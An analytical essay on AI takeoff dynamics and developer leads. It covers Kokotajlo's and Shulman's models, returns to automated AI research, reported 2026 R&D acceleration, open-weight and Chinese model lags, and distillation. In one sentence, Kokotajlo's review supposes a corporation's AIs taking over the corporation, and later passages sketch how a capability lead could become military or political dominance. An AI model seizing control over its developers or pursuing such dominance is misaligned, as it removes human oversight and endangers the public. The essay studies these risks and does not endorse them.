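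Kokotajlo said his argument holds only if leaks and spying don't speed up as much as innovation does. He expected them to be only a little faster than today, because people would still work in human institutions and use much the same internet, though he wasn't very confident of this. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. Britain tried to keep its industrial technology at home by law and failed because smugglers carried out blueprints and expertise, but he thought a whole economy was much harder to seal than one AI project. He also assumed that a leading project could run on investors' or government money for about five years without selling its best work.

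Under the leakage formula, the size of the lead depends heavily on whether leakage speeds up along with growth. If growth speeds up tenfold and leakage stays the same, a follower that would have settled at 80 percent of the front-runner's capability settles at 29 percent. The front-runner is then 3.5 times as capable, close to the fourfold advantage that Kokotajlo's cases suggest. If leakage speeds up by the same factor as growth, the front-runner stays only 1.25 times as capable.

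His own scenario was less favourable than he made it sound. The leading project starts a year ahead, and its lead shrinks to six months. He compared those six months to a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial era, but at 10 to 100 times the speed they correspond to 5 to 50 years, so only part of the range reaches thirty years.

### The mistake he found

Readers attacked the claim that a project could keep its lead for several years, but according to Kokotajlo none of them noticed the error in it. He explained the error himself in early 2021, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), and recommended leaving the original post out of a collection of the best posts of 2019.

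A given lead in ideas becomes a shorter lead in time when progress speeds up. Suppose a project has hoarded 30 more ideas than its rival, which can gain 10 ideas a year. The project is three years ahead. If progress becomes ten times faster and the rival can gain 100 ideas a year, the same 30 ideas give the project a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, it would need a lead of 300 ideas.

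If every project keeps all its ideas secret, a lead in time stays the same. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. If only a tenth of the leader's new ideas are its own and the rest come from published research, it is like a strong wind pushing both cars and supplying nine-tenths of their acceleration. The distance between them grows a little, but the gap in seconds shrinks sharply. Keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one in the twentieth century.

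In the leakage formula, published research raises a and b equally, so it cannot increase a − b, the front-runner's advantage in growth. For example, a front-runner might grow at 2 per year, doubling about every four months, while a rival does no research of its own and relies on published ideas and slow leaks (m = 0.25). If a tenth of the front-runner's growth comes from its own secrets, a − b is 0.2, and the rival settles at 56 percent of the front-runner's level, three and a half months behind. If three-tenths of the growth comes from secrets, a − b is 0.6, and the rival settles at 29 percent, about seven months behind.

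The rates are invented, but the comparison is relevant to a claim that Kokotajlo kept. He still thought that a corporation doing 30 percent of the world's strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a decisive strategic advantage. He also stood by the thirty-year rule. One reader argued that the flaw changed only the details, but Kokotajlo said that correcting it led to nearly the opposite conclusion. The more widely a takeoff is distributed, the more strongly general progress wears down anyone's lead.

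He did accept another reader's point that leaks might speed up less than technology, and on that basis still thought, with some hesitation, that a decisive advantage was more likely this time than in past transitions. According to the review, Christiano had also agreed that a major world power might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. They still disagreed about whether a company could do the same, which depends mostly on how much of the world's progress can happen inside one organisation and on whether [its lead helps it get further ahead](#).

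### From capability to power

A front-runner four times, or a hundred times, as capable as its rivals may still be unable to dominate them. Grace notes that the copies of an AI could together be worth more than the rest of humanity's efforts without giving anyone a strategic advantage, because different parties would control different copies. She thinks new technologies usually turn out this way.

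The lead needed also depends on whether attack or defence is cheaper. If stopping a missile costs a tenth as much as building one, an attacker needs more than ten times the defender's resources to get through. But attack might be cheaper. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) gives the example of an engineered microbe that costs little to release and a great deal to protect against. A follower far behind could then still do terrible damage, so the front-runner's lead would not make it safer.

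An attacker that destroyed 99 percent of an enemy's 1,000 nuclear warheads would still face ten. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to be able to overcome this deterrent. In the meantime, its rivals could expand their arsenals, keep them on higher alert or find allies, though the leader could answer each measure faster than they could devise new ones. If the estimate is right, the AI lead would have to last for years, because a rival six months behind would have the same AI long before the leader was ready to strike.

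The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and did not end up ruling the world. One participant in Grace's reading group thought it could have done so by bombing Soviet cities while building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its army, territory and manufacturing to Germany, and might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. Nobody can test either claim, but the Americans had few bombs at first, and their aircraft would have had to get through Soviet defences.

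Physical resources limit what a lead in software can do. Wars need equipment and trained people, as Christiano pointed out, and both take time to produce. Rivals can also join forces, and a front-runner twice as capable as each of three equal rivals is weaker than the three together.

*The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the essay series Situational Awareness, argues that a country can fall behind in stealth or hypersonic missiles and still keep the military balance, but that the leader in superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. The argument is strongest if superintelligence improves every weapon and factory at once, because a rival then can't make up for its lag in another field. But the leader still has to build the weapons and factories before others get superintelligence too.

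A small group can also gain far more power than its resources would suggest. A few hundred Spaniards under Cortés overthrew the Aztec empire, and Pizarro's men did the same to the Incas. Participants in the reading group objected that European diseases killed many of the defenders and that large numbers of local rebels fought on the Spanish side. Kokotajlo answered that an AI would have local allies too, and might act as strategic adviser to one side in a war between humans. In his review, he similarly imagines a corporation taking over the United States government through lobbying, activism and some dirty tricks rather than by fighting it, probably after its own AIs have taken over the corporation.

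## Can a lead in automated AI research widen by itself?

Kokotajlo's arithmetic treated a project's research speed as separate from the quality of its AI. Once AI systems do the research, a better system also finds improvements faster, so a small lead could help produce a larger one. Shulman had described how this might work in a November 2008 guest post answering Hanson's forecast for whole-brain emulation.

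### Shulman's model

The argument in Shulman's *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008) starts when the leading project can run an emulated engineer for less than it costs to hire a human one. From then on, the project is short of computers rather than skilled people, because it can copy its best engineers and run the copies fast enough to learn any skills they lack. A few thousand human employees of mixed ability had been enough to get that far, so Shulman expected millions of copies of the best ones to make enormous progress.

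His model has three quantities. The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years that have gone into improving the design. The hardware, h, is the amount of computing equipment the project has. The efficiency, e, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and it rises as knowledge grows. The project has h·e researchers at work, who add h·e researcher-years every year:

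ds/dt = h·e(s)

Shulman didn't say what form e(s) takes. He remarked that steady doubling would need a very particular form, and that ten times as much hardware would make the software improve explosively. A simple formula helps to show when he would be right:

e = k·s^r

Here k is a constant and r measures the returns to research. Each time knowledge doubles, a unit of hardware can run 2^r times as many researchers.

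Suppose two projects start with the same knowledge, s₀, and share nothing, but one has twice the other's hardware. If r is below 1, the solution is

s^(1−r) = s₀^(1−r) + (1−r)·h·k·t

If r is below 1, s₀ hardly matters after a long time, and the ratio between the two projects' knowledge settles at 2^(1/(1−r)). For r = 0.5, that is 4. If r is 1, both projects grow exponentially, the better-equipped one at twice the rate, and the ratio grows without limit. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and knowledge would become infinite in a finite time. Physical limits would stop any real project long before that, but the better-equipped project would reach runaway growth first, in half the time the other needed.

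The table shows the leader's knowledge as a multiple of the follower's, assuming the follower's knowledge initially grows at a rate of 1 per year. In the last column, the projects have equal hardware but the leader began six months earlier, and the times run from the follower's start.

| Returns r | Twice the hardware, same start | Same hardware, six-month head start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 after six months, 3.4 after ten years, never above 4 | 1.6 at first, 1.1 after ten years |
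| 1 | 1.6 after six months, about 22,000 after ten years | 1.6 throughout |
| 1.5 | 2.3 after six months, 42 after eleven months, runaway after a year | 1.8 at first, 4 after a year, runaway after 18 months |

A project with half the hardware takes twice as long to reach a given level, whatever the returns to research, r. But r determines whether the hardware advantage gives a fixed lead or a growing one. At r = 0.5, the follower is never behind by more than a factor of four. At r = 1.5, the delay is never longer than a year, but the leader becomes unreachable within that year. If two projects have equal hardware, a head start widens in relative terms only if r is above 1.

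On this formula, extra hardware speeds up the process but cannot turn a fading one into an explosion. Shulman's argument for an explosion therefore also depends on high returns. If returns are high, leakage at a fixed rate does little to stop the lead from widening, because the leader's growth keeps accelerating.

He suggested several ways to get the hardware. A government could give its project a large share of the country's server farms. A private project could have sped-up emulations write music, games and books, sell them through an existing company's website without revealing who made them, and spend the proceeds on computers. It could also secretly approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives.

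### Hanson's objection

Hanson thought Shulman had made "a basic economic confusion". He argued that profits make a firm richer but not better at finding new ways to get rich, and that others with money could also fund research. James Miller, another participant, added that a rival with good long-term prospects could borrow whatever it needed. Shulman replied that lenders would have to trust the courts to enforce repayment, and no court could do so against a borrower that had set off an intelligence explosion.

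Yudkowsky argued that because emulations can do research, whoever has the cheapest emulations also gets the cheapest research. Hanson replied that this overlooks opportunity cost, since a firm that uses its own product gives up the money it could have made by selling it. If an emulation costs $20 an hour to run and rents for $100, an hour of in-house research costs its owner $100 in lost rent, the same as a rival would pay. Hanson argued that if supplying itself at cost gave a firm such an advantage, firms would form large cooperatives to supply each other at cost. In practice, conglomerates tend to work better when broken up.

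Before Hanson gave this explanation, Shulman had argued that the first project to make emulations cheaper than human labour would earn far more from each dollar of research than anyone else could. If it sold the technology, copies would spread and competition would destroy its profits. Even a firm that cared only about money would therefore do better to keep the technology secret and improve it first. Yudkowsky added that many information companies keep their source code private and sell services or products instead.

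Hanson's reasoning works if several firms rent out similar emulations, since the market then sets one price for everybody. It works less well for a monopolist. Suppose a firm rents out 1,000 emulations at $100 an hour and would have to cut the price by five cents to find a customer for one more. The extra emulation would bring in about $100 an hour, but the firm would lose $50 an hour on the others. Keeping that emulation for research therefore costs the firm only $50 an hour, while a rival pays $100 to rent one. The monopolist gets its research at a discount, as Yudkowsky said, but the discount shrinks as rivals offer something similar.

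### How large are the returns to software research?

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) ask the same question about ordinary AI systems in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, which considers what would happen once AI does all of the research and development. They also use r for the returns to research effort, with the same dividing line at 1. Progress fades over time if r is below 1, continues at the same pace if r is exactly 1, and accelerates for as long as r stays above 1.

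One can estimate r by comparing past improvements in AI software with the research that went into them. If total research effort doubles and the same computers can then do four times as much, r is 2. Chan and colleagues rely mainly on Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates for three subfields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in this range and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half of full automation.

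Within this range, the better-equipped project in the two-project example could run away after two and a half years if r is 1.2, or in less than seven months if r is 1.9. Chan and colleagues describe the uncertainty as substantial. The estimates also come from a period when people did the research, and r may fall as researchers use up the easier discoveries. In computer hardware, farming and drug development, sustaining the same rate of progress has taken far more researchers over time.

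The number of researchers could grow very quickly, however. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands that leading firms now employ, if expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems. But millions of researchers would often duplicate one another's work, and Shulman's equation ignores this by counting every researcher-year equally. If the rate of discovery grows only with the square root of the number of researchers, doubling the hardware makes discovery only about 1.4 times as fast.

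### Could a shortage of chips prevent it?

Automated AI researchers need computers both to think and to run experiments. Shulman's model includes only the first use. Software might therefore improve until there are plenty of ideas but not enough chips to test them.

Whether a software-driven explosion would happen depends on how large the experiments have to be. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data available suggest that one is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Some ideas may work in a small model and fail in a large one, which would make large experiments necessary. But researchers already extrapolate from very small models to larger ones, and they may get better at it.

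The historical record doesn't separate the effects of research effort and computing power, because the two grew together. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that the raw computation in notable training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, while better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year. Improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting and tool use, added roughly another threefold by Anthropic's informal estimate. Together, these software improvements contributed more than chips, but nobody knows how much of them depended on having more chips for experiments every year.

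The bottleneck would change Shulman's example considerably. If experiments limit progress completely and each project has a fixed number of chips, both projects add knowledge at a constant rate. A project with twice the hardware ends up with twice the knowledge, and its relative lead then stops growing, as it does when r = 0 in the formula. The effect of a partial bottleneck would fall somewhere between this and a runaway lead. So a chip shortage may prevent an explosion and still leave the firm with the most chips permanently ahead.

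Chan and colleagues discuss other obstacles. Training runs can take three months or more, though firms can improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch. Some tasks may also be hard to automate. If people still had to do a fifth of the work at their old speed, even infinitely fast AI on the rest would make research only five times faster. An earlier paper by Davidson and others found that explosive growth was possible in principle if the share of automated work rose quickly enough. There are no good data on which tasks would take longest to automate.

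### Software, chips and factories

A lead also depends on which parts of AI development speed up. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes explosions by what AI improves. In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves only algorithms, data and code. In an AI-technology explosion, it also improves chip technology, such as chip design. In a full-stack explosion, it also improves chip production by helping to build and run the factories.

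They expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one company or country by default. One firm can do all the work in its own data centres and put a better model back to work almost at once. It needs nothing new from outside suppliers, so outsiders may gain nothing and not notice. This is the case closest to Shulman's model with h fixed.

If AI also has to improve chips, the firm needs chip designers, toolmakers and manufacturers, all of whom have other customers. A better chip raises h for every project that can buy it. It widens the leader's advantage only if the leader gets the chips first, gets more of them or keeps others from buying them. The cycle is also slower because a new generation of chips takes years to develop and manufacture. This delay gives followers time to copy the software.

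In a full-stack explosion, growth depends on mines, power stations, construction and heavy industry, so Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect power to be spread over many countries and industries. A country with mediocre AI and enormous factories might do well. The three kinds of explosion could also happen in sequence. If software improves explosively and then stalls for lack of chips, the firm that led in software starts the slower industrial race with the best AI, but others own most of what it needs.

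### Is it happening already?

AI now does much of the work inside the leading firms. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, showing that AI's share of approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

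Research output can grow more slowly than code output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), of the evaluation group METR, calculated that the eightfold increase would still imply more than a doubling of researchers' output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

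METR has produced the most detailed evidence on the pace of progress. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR considered most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. METR's best guess is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

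The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices of method gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. According to METR, the last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to the tests.

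METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but could not explain why it has lasted. METR attributes perhaps 80 percent of the present speed-up to AI, but most of its reasons are redacted.

Employees reported a much larger effect. In informal polls, those who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. People tend to judge their own productivity poorly. But if the figure were right, and AI had progressed only about 1.7 times as fast, each doubling of staff productivity would have added only about 16 percent to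 the pace. Something else, such as chips for experiments, would be holding research back. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months, but it was not confident of this. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis.

The 1.7 comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, derive it from METR's figures as the part of the speed-up that AI caused. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given a less than 4 percent chance of a speed-up this large by November.

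By November, all of them expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless firms slowed down substantially. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than stop using AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance of AI able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Simple extrapolations of past trends gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, gave a median of February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May moved the date later, because such runs typically had slower growth.

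Most of these methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own data, so they are not independent. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half. Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that benchmark-based forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. Data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than the benchmarks suggest. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time also grew much more slowly between June and October than such forecasts implied. Naam had little Anthropic data, and METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so both could be right.

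Christiano, who had long argued for a gradual takeoff and now sits on OpenAI's board, was alarmed too. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as seeing "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. The article says this is still an outlying view and that even METR's Ajeya Cotra wants far more concrete evidence.

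A speed-up at one firm widens its lead only if its rivals do not speed up as well. Suppose a firm is three months ahead and doubles its pace while its rival does not. After a year it leads by 15 months of progress at the old pace. If the rival doubles its pace on the same day, the lead shrinks to six weeks in calendar time, for the reason Kokotajlo gave when he corrected his own argument. OpenAI says it uses AI in practically all parts of the company, and Google reports using it in almost all technical design and coding. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in October that AI was already speeding up training and releases, according to therandomarchivist's blog post *2027*. None of the firms has published figures that allow a direct comparison of their speeds.

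Anthropic told METR that it redacted information because it could accelerate other developers, which suggests that Anthropic thinks others could copy part of its speed-up. Lifland and colleagues think that if the United States trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe, and perhaps the model itself.

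## How fast do AI advances reach the leaders' rivals today?

A speed-up inside one laboratory gives it a lasting lead only if other developers are slow to match the results. Several organisations now measure this delay, and their estimates range from about a week to about eight months, depending on whom they compare and what they test.

### The leading firms

In November 2026 no firm led for long. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gave it 174 points on its capabilities index, five more than the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point gain would normally take about four months. By November 17, Epoch AI had found OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable 5.2. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, which uses a different mix of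 tests, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second to Fable 5.2, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon came third when it was released on November 18. Three weeks earlier, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had topped the same ranking, though only selected users had access to it.

OpenAI could hardly have copied Fable 5.2 in eight days. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an article on how firms with few chips compete, assumes that a new training run takes about three months, even for a developer that already knows how to reproduce a rival's method. The two firms were almost certainly working in parallel, with similar chips, data and published research. The near-tie in November fits Hanson's expectation that projects working along similar lines would finish close together, but we can learn little from it about how fast secrets spread.

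### Closed and open-weight models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to their best models but keep the trained parameters on their own computers. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run, study or change it. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, including Kimi from Moonshot AI, GLM from Z.ai (also called Zhipu), and DeepSeek's models, which carry the company's name.

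From January 1 to May 28, 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025. For each day, Epoch AI measured the time since the last date on which no model was significantly better than the best open-weight model available that day.

Epoch AI uses a lenient test of whether an open model has caught up. It recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of them. Requiring the open model's best-estimate score to be higher lengthens the lag to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, scored 151.6 points, between GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro from November 18, 2025 (153.5). On best estimates, K2.6 was therefore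 at least five months behind, but its plausible range ran from 148 to 159, so it may have matched much newer models.

*The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, uses another method and estimates a similar lag of 4.4 months. The estimate is based on METR's ratings, which measure the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. Mozilla calculated a doubling time of only 3.9 months for open models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months.

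Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer called the publication partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The 4.4-month figure is more credible because it agrees with Epoch AI's findings, but the forecast that open models would catch up has held up less well since.

A short lag in time can also go with a large gap in ability. In June 2026, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 had by then reached 60, so GLM-5.2 was nine points behind the leader even though its level of ability was only 3.4 months old.

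### Catching up in cycles

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, models that reason at length, and models that act as agents. At the start of each, a leading firm jumped ahead, and the others worked out what it had done and caught up. Cloutier and colleagues compared open and closed models on tests typical of each era and found that open models took half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before, a trend that an average lag hides. Three eras are too few to establish a rule, and other tests might have given different times.

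The second half of 2026 looks like one such cycle. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July but had dropped to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). On September 1, Mozilla put the best open model only three points behind the closed leader on that index. By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put Fable 5.2 at 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in between, which explains part of the widening. The article also warns that Chinese models could fall nine months behind, but this projection depends on firms blocking distillation.

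### American and Chinese developers

The *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology), gives a longer lag than Epoch AI or Mozilla do. The specialised tests listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also give longer lags, as does the average in an earlier Epoch AI analysis, *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months*. Britain's AI Security Institute has estimated the lag in hacking ability, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

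| Comparison | Measured by | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and closed, one model on one index | yaroslavvb | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Open and closed, many tests | Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Open and closed, length of task | Mozilla | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Open and closed, hacking | UK AI Security Institute | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
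| Open and closed, hacking | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Open and closed, reasoning about furniture assembly | Epoch AI | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| China and the US, many tests | Epoch AI | average since 2023 | 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | CAISI | April 2026 | about 8 months |

These comparisons overlap considerably because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. The choice of tests probably explains much of the difference between the estimates. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. If so, the four-month estimate of the lag is too short.

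General rankings can also hide a large gap in one skill. In the month Kimi K3 ranked third overall, CAISI and its British counterpart tested its hacking ability. One of the tests in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives a model a known software flaw and checks whether it can build a complete working attack. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for top American models that the testers did not name.

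A follower can do a great deal without matching the leader. An attacker, for example, only needs a model capable enough for the job. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at hacking, could exploit the delay between the publication of a Firefox security fix and its arrival on users' computers. It turned the fixes for six releases into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

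### How methods get out

Rivals can learn from a new product that something is possible, even if its makers publish nothing about how it works. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners achieved soon after the first runner did. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other laboratories produced their own within months, some with much less computing. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10^24 operations to train its reasoning model R1, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and with limited public information.

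Researchers also carry methods with them when they change jobs, but not only from leaders to followers. Among US firms, the richest often hire researchers away from the others. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Some who returned to China are prominent, including Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, and Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist at Tencent. But Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and offer fewer chips for experiments. On these numbers, the movement of researchers between the two countries favours the United States.

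Everyone, including the leading firms, can see how open-weight models are built, so these models help leaders as well as followers. Ordinary users benefit less, because running the models can require a lot of hardware. Kimi K3's files are about 1.5 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup for it uses at least 64 specialised chips. The best open model that fits on a single graphics chip scores 23 points below the top on the Artificial Analysis index, a much larger gap than four months of progress would produce.

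Qian argues that even Chinese and American laboratories train their models on largely the same internet text, most of it Western, because only about 1.1 percent of web content is in Chinese and the big Chinese platforms block outside crawlers. This shared text matters less now because computing is shifting from pre-training, which teaches a model from general text, to post-training, which then improves it with specialised data and practice tasks. SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training took about 5 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 and will take 55 percent by late 2026, while pre-training's share falls from 67 percent to 7 percent. Each firm produces or buys much of its post-training material privately, so rivals' training overlaps less than it did two years ago.

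### Distillation

A developer distils a rival's model by sending it a very large number of questions and tasks, often through ordinary paid access, saving the answers, and training its own model to imitate them. Strictly, distillation means teaching one model to match another's probabilities for every possible next word, and outsiders usually cannot see those probabilities. Epoch AI therefore considers the popular use of the term inaccurate.

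Distillation takes little text by the standards of AI training. About four billion tokens (words or parts of words) can be enough to distil R1. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax, a Chinese developer, may have collected 100 billion from Claude. How much ability transfers depends on the size of the receiving model. The smaller models in the table are versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 distilled from R1. The sizes count the parameters a model uses at any one time. AIME and MATH consist of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA of graduate-level science questions.

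| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, largest version | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, smallest version | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model keeps most of R1's score on MATH but little of it on GPQA, where guessing among four answers would give 25 percent. Distillation passes on a narrow skill far more cheaply than broad knowledge. A follower also still needs some training of its own, because models develop general reasoning largely through trial and error on many kinds of task, and the follower has to build those tasks and pay to train on them. From several imperfect examples, Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the computing needed for broad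 ability several-fold.

There is a dispute over how much Chinese developers owe to distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. By April 2026 Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. The Korea Times reported that on September 8 the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency jointly accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models through "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress came from it. American firms want Washington to regulate distillation, according to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* (2026), so they stand to gain if it looks serious. Even if the accusations are true, we can't tell from them how much the copied answers improved the Chinese models.

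Since then, developers have made distillation harder. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and firms increasingly hide the reasoning a model writes before its answer, which is the part a rival would most like to copy. Tom's Hardware cites a report that DeepSeek is struggling with this.

### What holds rivals back

The largest barrier is computing power. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Most of a laboratory's computing goes to experiments, so a firm with few chips finds it harder to discover new methods as well as to use them. If distillation and borrowed methods let a follower do with one chip what would otherwise take four, a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips could do what the leader does with 40 percent of its own. This helps explain why followers have stayed months rather than years behind, and why they haven't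 caught up. Epoch AI thinks followers could pass the leader only by innovating faster themselves, and sees no reason to expect that from the firms with the least computing power.

The gap in chips may be growing. American firms are building data centres that will each hold millions of chips, while export controls limit what Chinese firms can buy. Many Chinese firms rented chips in other Asian countries until the US Commerce Department tightened the rules. Zhipu has reportedly postponed releases as a result. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei chips, but by Tom's Hardware's figures, Huawei's forthcoming chip will run AI models at about a twenty-fifth of the speed of Nvidia's latest.

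Secrecy also slows the spread of methods, because a rival that can see only the finished product must experiment to find out which of many possible changes mattered. Few outsiders know how well the firms protect their models. A thief who took a model's parameters would skip both the research and the training run, but would still need chips to run the model.

Developers can also keep a model to themselves, which prevents rivals from querying and distilling it. In September OpenAI announced that it would release Astra widely but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). On November 24 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the strongest can be released safely.

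All the lags in the table compare models that the public can use, or at least test. If a follower matches a firm's public model four months after its release, but the firm had that model in-house for three months before releasing it, the follower is seven months behind what the firm could do. Followers may have unreleased models too, which would offset some of this difference. But a leader that stopped releasing its best work would appear to lose its lead even while that lead was growing. Nobody outside the two firms has measured how far ahead their private models are.

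### Weaknesses that two firms found separately

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that, as far as anyone knows, are very hard to solve without a key, so a better way of solving one weakens every system that depends on it. In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic used an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find two such improvements, and described them openly. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), one significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use.

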